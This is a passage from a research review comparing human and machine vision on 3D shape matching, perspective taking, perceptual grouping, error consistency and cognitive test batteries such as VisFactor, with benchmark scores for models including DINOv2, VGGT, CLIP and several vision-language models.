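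The benchmark puts two-way and three-way choices on one scale:

score = (proportion correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An observer scores 0.70 by answering correctly 80 percent of the time with three options, or 85 percent with two.

| Observer | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.44 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.40 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.33 |
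| CLIP, huge | 0.33 |
| CLIP, large | 0.28 |
| CLIP, base | 0.23 |
| MAE, three sizes | −0.06 to −0.04 |

The giant DINOv2 has 13 times as many parameters as the base version but closes only about a quarter of the gap to people. DINOv2 had the highest coarse-similarity score of the untuned encoders in the AligNet study and resembled people on contrast masking, so neither result would have predicted its weakness here. MAE's score may be weaker evidence about MAE itself, because Bonnen and colleagues point out that their method could suit DINOv2's training best and that other encoders might do better with a different method.

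Triplets that are hard for DINOv2 also tend to be hard for people, but the match is loose. Human and DINOv2 accuracy correlated at 0.58 across the 25 types of triplet and 0.35 across individual triplets. DINOv2 therefore accounts for 34 percent of the variation in human accuracy between types and 12 percent between triplets (the squares of the correlations). Noise in the human data explains little of the remaining variation, because the results of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.95 across types and 0.93 across triplets. Models often fell to chance where people struggled, but Bonnen and colleagues found that people stayed fairly accurate where models failed.

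People took longer on the triplets that DINOv2 found hard, and the extra time may explain their advantage. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw images for less than a tenth of a second were about as accurate as vision models. With more time, people can move their eyes from one part of an object to another. Eye tracking on the colour photographs showed that different people looked at much the same parts (a correlation of 0.94), but DINOv2's attention maps predicted where they looked no better than chance. DINOv2 also does the same amount of processing for every image, and it computes each image's embedding without comparing it to the other two.

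### A model that looks at several views together

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first model to match human accuracy on this benchmark. The model, VGGT, learns from sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene. It processes the pictures in each set together and has to predict the distance to the surface at every pixel and the position of each camera.

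VGGT also produces a confidence value, c, for the depth at each pixel. Apart from a second error term for the change in depth between neighbouring pixels, its training minimises

Σ (c |d̂ − d| − α log c)

where d̂ is the predicted depth, d is the true depth, α is a constant, and the sum runs over pixels. High confidence makes an error more costly, while low confidence incurs a cost through the logarithm. If the model expects an error of e, the total is smallest when c = α/e, so halving the expected error doubles the best confidence. Depth should be easier to work out from two pictures of the same surface than from pictures of different objects. A matching pair should therefore get higher confidence.

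To get VGGT's answer to a MOCHI item, the researchers gave it each pair of images and averaged its confidence over the pixels. Suppose the confidence is 8 for the two views of one chair, and 5 and 4 for the pairs that include the other chair. Averaging the two pairs that include each image gives 6.5, 6 and 4.5, and the image with the lowest average is the odd one out. VGGT was not trained on this task.

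On the scale from chance to perfect, VGGT averaged 83.0 percent and people 78.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5 percent when the researchers compared its embeddings by cosine similarity. With a trained classifier, it had reached 40 percent in 2024, still less than half of VGGT's score. Only VGGT has closed the gap with people in average accuracy on MOCHI. DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, which also learn from several views of a scene, did not reach human level.

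VGGT also seems to have difficulty with the same trials as people, but the evidence is weaker than the headline correlations suggest. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence favoured one answer. Human accuracy rose from 63.0 percent in the lowest group to 92.5 percent in the highest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual trials, so this figure is not comparable with DINOv2's 0.35.

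People also responded about a second more slowly on trials that VGGT solved only in its last layers than on those it solved in its first. The correlation between response time and solution layer was 0.80 across groups, but only 0.159 after controlling for VGGT's confidence. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa caution that the match in timing may reflect trial difficulty rather than a shared method. VGGT goes through its layers once and has no equivalent of eye movements.

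In a forced choice like MOCHI's, a model only has to give the matching pair more confidence than the others, so the task does not test whether it can detect that no two pictures match. Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, found that VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and a similar model, Fast3R, can produce detailed geometry from unrelated scenes, repeated pictures or random noise. Their study did not use MOCHI's images, but it gives reason to doubt that VGGT would detect that all three pictures showed different chairs.

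### Training or kind of representation?

Most vision models may fail at MOCHI because they learned from the wrong data, or because their representations are unsuited to three-dimensional structure. VGGT's success favours the first explanation, since it is a general-purpose transformer with no geometry built in. But comparing it with DINOv2 does not isolate the effect of training, because VGGT also has many more layers and processes two images at once.

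According to Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, the DINOv2 network inside VGGT is frozen, so its features must already contain enough information for later layers to work out which object is which. The 2024 test may have missed some of this information because it pooled DINOv2's features into a single summary of each image. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) likewise found that the similarity of a model's features across views can be a poor guide to how much three-dimensional structure they contain, because features of the same point can differ between views even when a small trained network can recover the structure from them.

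*Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about training. The researchers trained two versions of each of three network designs on renderings of about 30,000 everyday objects. The single-view version learned from one image of an object at a time, while the multi-view version had to connect different views of the same object. They tested the networks on new objects from the same 13 categories. As in MOCHI, the task was to choose which of two images showed the same object as a third, so guessing would be right half the time. The wrong option always came from the same category as the right one.

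| Network | Single-view training | Multi-view training |
|---|---|---|
| Light field network | below 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Convolutional network | below 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | below 0.60 | 0.78 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A light field network models space more explicitly. It turns an image into a description of the colour of every ray of light around the object, and can use that description to draw the object from any angle. The two figures for its multi-view version come from two stages of the network.

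The light field network gives the cleanest comparison, because its two versions differ only in whether they were trained to redraw the object from the original viewpoint or from a new one. This one change had a large effect, which is strong evidence that training matters. The single-view convolutional network was trained to name categories, so its task changed as well. The benefit seems to come from learning which pictures show the same object, and having more pictures is probably not enough. DINOv2 networks, with no training on these renderings, averaged 0.73.

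The kind of representation may matter too. The light field network was the closest to people, but it differed from the convolutional network in both design and training objective, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Multi-view training also generalized poorly to new kinds of object. When O'Connell and colleagues left cars, planes or chairs out of the training data, accuracy on the missing category fell markedly for every design. On abstract shapes, the best network was about as accurate as people (64 versus 65 percent), but their accuracies on individual trials agreed no more than chance.

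VGGT matched human accuracy on both abstract and familiar shapes, so training on a wider range of scenes may overcome the problem with new objects. The evidence therefore suggests that success at shape matching depends mainly on training, although DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3 also learned from several views and failed. VGGT still learns differently from a child, because its training supplies true depths and camera positions, which only loosely resemble the signals people get from having two eyes and moving around.

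### Judging what someone else can see

A person at a kitchen table can often tell that a kettle hides the mug from someone sitting opposite. Psychologists call this visual perspective taking. The observer has to work out where a line of sight runs through the scene, which requires more than matching shapes. *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in people and 327 models.

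The researchers turned videos of real objects into three-dimensional scenes and placed a green camera and a red ball in each. Observers judged which of the two was closer to them in one task, and whether the ball was visible from the camera in the other. Both tasks used the same 94 test images, so a difference in results cannot come from the pictures. People had 20 practice examples and three seconds per image. For most models, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings, using up to 7,480 images. They gave vision-language models the same instructions and examples that people received.

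| | Which is closer? | Can the camera see the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Models before fine-tuning | 15 within the human range, 3 above it | Best model 53.8% |
| Models after fine-tuning | 97% of models above people | 4 models at human level |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

People scored 86.8 percent on perspective taking. Linsley and colleagues overstate this as nearly perfect, but people still did far better than the models. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52 percent and Claude 3 scored 50 percent. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at judging depth (a correlation of 0.66), so networks seem to pick up cues to depth as they get better at recognising objects. These cues evidently did not help them judge lines of sight.

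A model's accuracy at judging depth can also depend on familiar conditions. In *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision*, Zuo, Kayan and colleagues (2024) asked models and people which of two marked points in a street scene was closer. MiDaS, a network built to estimate depth, was right 90.4 percent of the time on upright images but 73.9 percent on upside-down ones. People scored about 83 percent on both.

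Four models caught up with people on perspective taking after fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a network's weights to the task. To test what they had learned, Linsley and colleagues built a second version in which the viewpoint and a central object stay fixed while the camera and ball move in small steps across the scene. Partway through, the object blocks the line between camera and ball, then stops blocking it. An observer who follows the line of sight should have no special difficulty. Three people averaged 87 percent, but the best fine-tuned model scored 66 percent, and Linsley and colleagues say the models as a group were back at chance.

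Maps of the pixels that influenced the models' answers showed that the models had learned to find the camera and the ball. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the size and position of the two objects in the picture instead of the line between them. The researchers could not determine exactly how the models used size and position, but a hypothetical example shows how this could go wrong. If the training scenes happened to have an obstacle in the way whenever the camera and ball were far apart, a model could answer "hidden" for every distant pair. That rule would fail once the objects moved in small steps past a single obstacle. Only three people took this version of the test, although their result was close to that of the 20 who took the first version.

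The failure shows that a model can train on thousands of labelled examples without learning to trace lines of sight if a simpler rule also fits the examples. The networks may still be able to represent a line of sight. A better test of that would use training scenes in which size and position give no clue to the answer.

No later results on 3D-PC seem to have appeared, so its scores for vision-language models describe systems that are now several generations old. Related tests suggest that newer models still have the problem. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models fell to chance or below when they had to combine what another person could see with where things were from that person's position. They failed in similar ways when the scenes were drawn in text characters, so the difficulty is not purely visual. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*,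 Wang, Li and colleagues asked 103 models how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side. Most did worse than chance, and about three-quarters of the errors repeated the view from the model's own side. Both tests require models to work out how things look from another position, which is harder than judging whether something is visible from there, as 3D-PC requires.

VGGT would be an obvious model to test on 3D-PC, because it estimates depths and camera positions, which a program could use to calculate many lines of sight. Its success on MOCHI does not show that it would succeed on 3D-PC, since matching two views of a chair does not require working out what the chair blocks from view.

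## Perceptual grouping

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues) argues that shortcuts like the one the fine-tuned models learned in the 3D-PC study can also give a model a high score for resembling people. In a typical comparison, models and people respond to a large pool of images that differ in colour, texture, shape and much else. Each model gets one score for how well it predicts the human responses. Because all these features vary at once, the score can't show which of them produced the match. A model can also predict human responses without working the way people do, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock despite working in a completely different way.

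Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment with real networks. Experimenters added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that indicated the object's category, and the network learned to classify by the patch. When they placed the patches close together for categories that produce similar responses in a monkey's visual cortex, the network's distances between images matched the monkey's brain recordings about as well as those of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

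They propose controlled experiments, which change one factor and hold the rest constant. Comparing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, for example, shows how much recognition depends on shape. Some benchmarks include such conditions but don't separate their effects. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, averages over the conditions.

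Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept many of the failures that Bowers and colleagues list but call them a "snapshot in time". For example, networks once handled distorted images badly, but some now match or outperform people on them. Wichmann and colleagues add that, for many of the effects in question, no other model that works on actual images succeeds either. They want models that both predict and explain. Another commentary, *Let's move forward* (2023), defends shared benchmarks and argues that building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field.

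Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that they don't want to abandon networks. They added that controlled experiments also test predictions, but under conditions designed to rule out confounds. That seems right. Networks' progress is a good reason not to treat today's failures as permanent, but it doesn't resolve the problem of confounds, because a future model could earn a perfect score in the same way as the network that relied on patches.

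### Closure and similarity

Perceptual grouping suits controlled experiments because psychologists have studied it for a century. The Gestalt psychologists described rules by which people organise separate elements into wholes. One is closure, the tendency to complete a shape that has gaps, so that a ring of dashes looks like a circle. Another is similarity, the tendency to group elements that share a colour or form, which lets a reader see all the red points in a scatterplot as one series.

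According to Bowers and colleagues, networks trained on ImageNet show some sensitivity to closure in their later layers but lack several other grouping effects. When two images each have a dot in a different place, people tell them apart faster if both also contain the same extra dots, because the dots then form groups that differ in spacing or slant. The networks instead treated the pairs with extra dots as more alike.

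*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of experiment that Bowers and colleagues recommend. It tested contour integration, a process closely related to closure, in which the viewer joins separate fragments into one outline. Fifty people saw pictures of everyday objects, each for a fifth of a second, and chose among 12 categories. Some pictures were full photographs, some were complete outlines, and the rest showed only fragments of the outline, at nine levels from 12 to 100 percent of the maximum number that fitted without overlapping.

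People and most models did very well on the photographs and complete outlines. The table gives approximate accuracy on the fragmented outlines, calculated from the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results. Guessing would give an accuracy of 8 percent.

| Fragments shown | People (%) | Models with a classifier trained on fragmented images (%) | Models used unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
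| 12% | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35% | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100% | 83 | 44 | 15 |

The models with a trained classifier do as well as people at 12 percent, where the pictures are sparsest, but improve much less with each added fragment. This suggests that they are poor at joining fragments, since a general difficulty with sparse pictures should have shown up most clearly at 12 percent.

In a second manipulation, half the participants saw fragments that were short line segments following the outline, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. People did better with segments, as one would expect if they were linking each piece to the next. The models did too, although the effect was smaller.

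The results support Wichmann and colleagues too. Across 1,038 models, accuracy correlated with the number of training images (0.81), and the few models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, came close to human accuracy with no training on the task. It could not have memorised the pictures, because the experimenters had not published them.

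### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency as a measure of shared mistakes. Its formula is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. The share expected by chance, c_exp, depends on their accuracies p₁ and p₂:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two observers each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so c_exp is 0.68. κ then depends on how many of their 20 errors they share.

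| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that when two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.50 would result if one copied half of the other's answers and gave the rest independently at the same accuracy.

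κ is harder to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If a person is right on 72 of 100 pictures and a model on 85, κ can't exceed 0.62, even if the person also misses all 15 that the model misses. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can seem less human-like just because it is more accurate. They recommend using images that people get right about half the time.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann stress that shared errors are necessary for two observers to be using the same strategy but do not prove that they are. They found in 2020 that convolutional networks shared hardly more errors with people than chance would produce, both on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues later found, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human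 and machine vision*, that the best of 52 models had caught up with people in accuracy on most of 17 sets of altered images, but a large gap in error consistency remained. On the distorted images of *LAION-C* (2025), models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

### Four grouping tasks

In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on closure and similarity. They took the human answers from earlier studies instead of collecting new data.

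| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes (closure) | Name a filled black silhouette, with 16 options | 80 | Ten people's answers to each image |
| Mark colours (similarity) | Pick the odd one out of three coloured chart marks | 120 | Judgments of colour similarity from 20 online workers |
| Colour series (similarity) | Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | Published estimates that people can handle 6 to 12 colours |
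| Objects (similarity) | Pick the odd one out of three THINGS photographs | 500 | The most common human choice |

Only the silhouettes allow a comparison of accuracy with error consistency, because they have both correct answers and individual human responses. People named 71.9 percent of them correctly, and the error consistency (κ) between pairs of people averaged 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. The other 30 had a median κ of about 78 percent of the human value. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38.

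This table shows some of the models. BEiT, like MAE, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and LLaVA-1.5 is an open VLM built around a CLIP encoder.

| | Silhouettes: accuracy (%) | Silhouettes: κ | Mark colours (%) | Colour series (%) | Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 | – | – | – |
| BEiT | 36.2 | 0.172 | 50.8 | 92.5 | 39.0 |
| MAE | 38.8 | 0.188 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 36.4 |
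| DINOv2 | 80.0 | 0.441 | 70.0 | 52.5 | 43.2 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.0 | 0.452 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 69.6 | 0.292 | 71.4 | 21.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 | 54.2 | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| Always giving the same answer | 6.3 | 0 | 35 | – | 39 |

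The four models that matched people are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, agreeing with the group of ten people about as well as the group's most typical members did. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, agreement ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. About three-quarters of the models scored at least 0.313, so they agreed with the group at least as well as its least typical member did.

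These rankings are rough because the test has only 80 silhouettes. Of the 34 models with higher accuracy than people, more than half have a 95 percent interval that includes the human average. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval for κ between two observers was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. Averaging over ten people removes some of that noise, but the gap between 0.589 and 0.489 could still be due to chance.

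The accuracy comparison also favours the models. People saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, while the models had no such limit. For the encoders, Athreya and Malladi used another 80 silhouettes to build an average embedding for each category, and took the category with the nearest average as the encoder's answer.

Silhouettes are also an odd test of closure, because the outline of a filled silhouette has no gaps to fill. Bowers and colleagues cite evidence that networks can recognise silhouettes from small details of the outline. Roughening the edge hurt the networks more than rearranging the object's parts did, while people showed the opposite pattern. Bowers and colleagues object that benchmarks in general don't vary the features an observer might be using, and this objection also applies to a high κ on silhouettes. The fragmented outlines used by Lonnqvist and colleagues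 are a better test of grouping.

The four tasks ranked the models quite differently, with rank correlations between tasks of only 0.15 to 0.62. Among the encoders, DINOv2 agreed best with people on mark colours, and CLIP agreed best on objects. BEiT counted colour series better than any other model but had the lowest error consistency on silhouettes.

Small samples must account for part of this disagreement, because noise in the scores lowers the correlations between them. The margin of error is up to about 15 points for colour series and 9 for mark colours. Still, colour-series scores range from 0 to 92.5 percent, far more than that margin could explain. The colour-series score also measures whether the model counted correctly, which isn't the same as agreeing with people. A human-like model should become less accurate somewhere between 6 and 12 colours, and no type of model showed this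 pattern.

### Why open VLMs did worse than encoders

The seven open VLMs did badly on both odd-one-out tasks. On the object task, none of them beat the score they would get by always choosing the same position, and only three did on the mark-colour task. Encoders like the ones inside these models did much better. CLIP, for example, agreed with people on 49.8 percent of the object triplets, compared with 32.2 percent for LLaVA-1.5.

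Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the grouping information in a VLM's encoder reaches its answers. The zero-shot method gives an encoder the three images separately, whereas a VLM receives all three in one picture. The VLM has to find the numbered items, compare them and turn the result into a number, and it can lose information at any of these steps. Several of the small models gave nearly the same number every time.

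The silhouette results support this explanation. In that task the model only has to name one object, and LLaVA-1.5 had almost the same error consistency as CLIP (0.452 and 0.453). A more direct test would score each VLM's encoder alone on the same triplets.

Models can do well even when they have to answer in words. Ten of the 23 closed models beat the best encoder on objects, and eight beat it on mark colours. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, beat it on both. The companies don't disclose enough about how they trained these models to show why some do better than others. Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 on silhouettes but much less consistent with people.

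### Sensitivity to overall layout

Grouping requires a model to relate parts of an image that lie far apart. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, tested this with an odd-one-out task. Each trial had one photograph and two synthetic versions of it that kept the local textures but scrambled the layout. A scrambled picture of a dog, for example, would contain patches of fur in no particular arrangement. Across 16,800 trials, 32 people saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and picked the most different one. Li and colleagues computed each model's choices from its final embeddings, without training it on the task.

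Most networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs did worse than people. Networks trained without category labels, especially MAE and CLIP, did much better, and some versions of MAE scored higher than people. Architecture mattered less than training, since a convolutional network also improved greatly when it learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

Further training on classification sharply lowered these networks' scores, regardless of how they were first trained. Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier can succeed by detecting local parts, so training on classification does little to preserve information about how those parts are arranged.

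The final embeddings lost more of this ability than the network as a whole did. A network trained first to fill in missing parts of images and then to classify images scored 69.8 percent, where chance is 33 percent. When Li and colleagues kept only the strongest 20 percent of its activations and set the rest to zero, the score rose to 94.6 percent. The same step raised an ordinary classifier's score from 62.1 to 88.1 percent. In a CLIP model, classification training mainly affected the last few layers.

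Li and colleagues point out that the task measures a precondition for grouping and does not test the Gestalt rules directly. It may not even isolate layout, because a program synthesised two of the three images and a model might pick out the third, a photograph, by the traces of synthesis in the others. To save computing time, Li and colleagues ran the synthesis for 10 steps instead of 100, which could have left more of these traces. Some early layers of ordinary classifiers scored close to 100 percent, as one would expect if simple local cues were enough.

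More direct evidence comes from the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Part of MAE's internal activity separated the triangle from its background when the wedges lined up, but not when they pointed in other directions. This comparison changes only the direction of the wedges, but it covers just a few images.

MAE came near the top of the layout test, but in Athreya and Malladi's results it had the second-lowest error consistency on silhouettes. A model can detect that a picture's layout is intact without recognising the object, but naming a silhouette requires knowledge of categories, which MAE's training never supplied.

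## Cognitive test batteries for vision-language models

To test whether a model can reason about a picture, researchers usually have to tell it what to work out. An encoder takes no instructions, so researchers can only measure distances between its embeddings or train a classifier on them, and the classifier may learn a shortcut instead of the intended skill. Researchers can give a VLM the same written instructions as a person, without training it on the task. Most tests of visual reasoning therefore use VLMs.

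However, a VLM's failures are hard to interpret. In a typical VLM, a small connecting network converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use to produce an answer. A wrong answer can come from any of these three parts. Some open VLMs grouped objects much worse than encoders like their own, which suggests that information can get lost after the encoder.

### Locating a failure

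One control replaces the picture with a written description. If the model then answers correctly, its reasoning was good enough for the problem as described, and the original failure probably arose earlier, when it processed the picture. Another control removes the picture to measure how often the model can guess the answer from the question alone. Researchers can also train a simple classifier to read the relevant fact from the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds where the model fails, the model had the information internally but didn't use it in its answer.

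*See, Think, Use* (2026) combines two checks to sort a VLM's errors. Suppose a picture shows three mugs and the model answers that there are four. One check has the model draw a box around each mug, and the other has it answer the same question from a text that a person wrote.

| Boxes | Answer from the text | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Seeing |
| Right | Wrong | Thinking |
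| Right | Right | Seen but not used |

Asking a model to draw boxes is a stricter check than asking for a number, because the model can guess a number from what kitchens usually contain but has to choose a location for each box. But counting questions score only the number of boxes, so three boxes for three mugs count as correct even if one is around the kettle. A model might also register all three mugs but be bad at drawing boxes. Where the researchers did not run the text check, they assumed the model would have passed it, so some thinking errors may be labelled "seen but not used". The method also can't distinguish failures in the encoder from failures in the connecting network, which would require testing the encoder alone on the same pictures.

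### VisFactor: human ability tests for models

In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1976 battery of 72 tests that psychologists use to measure narrow mental abilities in people. They dropped seven tests that require drawing or listening and 45 that work with text alone. The remaining 20 make up their benchmark, VisFactor. The table describes ten of them and gives the scores of 31 university students.

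| Subtest | Task | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy a line figure onto a grid and name the dot where it ends | 98.3 |
| Cube comparisons | Decide whether two drawings could show the same cube, turned | 98.3 |
| Map planning | Find the shortest route and the building it passes | 96.7 |
| Identical pictures | Decide whether two pictures are exactly the same | 91.7 |
| Card rotations | Tell a rotated shape from a mirrored one | 83.3 |
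| Concealed words | Read a word with parts of its letters missing | 76.7 |
| Paper folding | Work out where holes appear when a punched sheet is unfolded | 63.3 |
| Hidden figures | Find a simple shape inside a complex pattern | 61.7 |
| Gestalt completion | Name an object from an incomplete drawing | 55.0 |
| Diagramming relationships | Decide which circles show how three groups of things overlap | 51.7 |

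In the paper-folding test, for example, one image shows a square sheet being folded step by step and then punched. Suppose the sheet has four rows and four columns, the right half folds over the left, and the bottom half then folds up over the top. The punch goes through row 2 of column 1, where the paper is four layers thick. Unfolding the bottom half mirrors the hole into row 3, and then unfolding the right half mirrors both holes into column 4. The sheet ends up with holes in rows 2 and 3 of columns 1 and 4.

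A second image shows an unfolded sheet with holes, and the model must say whether the number and position of the holes are right. A solver who shifted the holes across instead of mirroring them would expect the second pair in column 3. The original test offers five possible sheets. VisFactor asks about each one separately and gives credit only if all five answers are right, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

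In January 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that the students averaged 78.8 percent and GPT-5.1, the best of 23 models, averaged 30.2 percent. Combining the best model on each subtest would score only 40.0 percent. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so these results do not cover the models in the newer studies below. The students did 20 items per subtest under the same scoring rules, and three students answered each question. They are a useful comparison group but too few and too similar to provide norms for the general population.

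The strict scoring makes the gap look larger than it would on single answers. If every item needed five independent answers, a model scoring 30 percent would have gotten 79 percent of the answers right, and students scoring 79 percent would have gotten 95 percent right. Models would still make about four times as many errors as students, though this conversion is rough because the real subtests vary in how many answers they need.

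The conversion also weakens one of Huang and colleagues' arguments. Most models scored 30 to 50 percent on identical pictures. Huang and colleagues take these middling scores as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning, because people should either manage such an easy task or fail it completely. But ordinary imprecision is enough to explain the scores, since each item requires five correct comparisons and a model that got 79 to 87 percent of single comparisons right would score in this range.

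The copying test includes a control that gives the items as text. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, solved 6.2 percent of the items from pictures, and no model solved more than 18.8 percent. GPT-4.1 solved every item when it received the starting point and the direction of each line as numbers, so its failure with pictures came before the final calculation. But the numbers reduce the task to addition, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could reason about space if its vision were better. In a related test with 20 lines at various angles, models misjudged every line as the nearest 45-degree diagonal.

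Models did best on the memory tests, which Huang and colleagues used to find out what the models rely on. In one test, the model receives a set of pictures paired with numbers, then sees one picture again and must give its number. The researchers made versions with 80 pairs, using either ordinary objects or abstract line patterns.

| Model | Objects (%) | Line patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 33.3 |
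| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max (April 2025) | 73.8 | 7.1 |

Accuracy stayed high for odd but nameable pictures, such as a horse on the moon, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the drop. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models match pictures by concepts they can name rather than by visual pattern. If so, a test like THINGS would not expose the weakness, because all its photographs show nameable objects. The study does not report how people do with 80 line patterns, which they would probably also find harder than objects. The test may also measure something different in models than in people, because models keep all the pairs in their input and don't need to remember them.

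VisFactor measures accuracy, so it shows that students solve more items than the models do, but not whether the same items are hard for both.

### Intuitive physics

People can often tell at a glance that a stack of plates is about to fall. Psychologists call this kind of quick, untaught prediction intuitive physics. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by Schulze Buschoff and others in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which measured both accuracy and agreement with people. According to the later paper, VLMs did poorly on tasks such as judging whether a tower of blocks was stable, and their answers did not fit human behaviour well. Another 2025 study found that models trained on such tasks became good at them but did not gain skills that carried over to new ones.

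The February 2026 study tested whether models learn more general physics by acting and seeing how well the action worked, as children may do when they play with blocks. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 computer-generated pictures for each of several tasks. In one, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In others, it gave the distance to move a misplaced block, which was either on top of the tower or on the ground beside it.

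One version of the model learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on the resulting tower. For a move that left the tower stable, the reward was

20 · e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between the block and its best position. For a move that left it unstable, the reward was 2 · e^(−d²) − 2. At a distance of 0.5, a stable tower would earn 15.6 points and an unstable one would lose 0.4. A second version of the model learned by copying correct answers instead.

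| Training task | Test | Trial and error | Copying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | New pictures, same task | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Judging stability | Photographs of real wooden towers | 60% | 59% |
| Centring the top block | New pictures, same task | 20.0 points | 20 points |
| Centring the top block | Centring a block on the ground | −0.2 points | −0.3 points |

Both versions performed almost perfectly on the task they had trained on, but neither generalized reliably to other tasks. A model that could centre the top block almost perfectly scored below zero when the block started on the ground, even though the main difference was that the block had to move farther. On the photographs of real towers, both versions did worse than the average person.

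The failure occurred even though the necessary information was present in the model. A simple classifier could read a tower's stability from the untrained model's internal activity, although the model often answered wrongly. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to determine the answer, so this is weaker evidence of physical understanding than it seems. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also showed some sign of transfer, as it learned to judge stability faster if it had first learned to centre the top block.

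These results are accuracy and reward scores. The only comparison with people uses their average accuracy on 100 photographs, so the experiment can't show whether models and people misjudge the same towers. The models were also small, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. A much larger model with more varied training might transfer what it learns.

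In *Towards aligned body representations in vision models*, Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models match a human pattern of errors. The study, from December 2025, starts from the idea that people track moving objects by their rough outlines, much as a video game treats a detailed character as a few simple blocks when it calculates collisions. In an earlier experiment, 50 people saw a polygon for one second, a blank screen for two seconds, and then the polygon again, sometimes with a small piece added. People missed the change more often when the piece was in a hollow of the shape than when it stuck out, perhaps because their mental outline had already filled in the hollow.

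Gizdov and colleagues tested seven networks that separate objects from their backgrounds. None was a VLM. They measured how much each network's outline of the polygon changed:

change = (area after − area before) / area of the added piece

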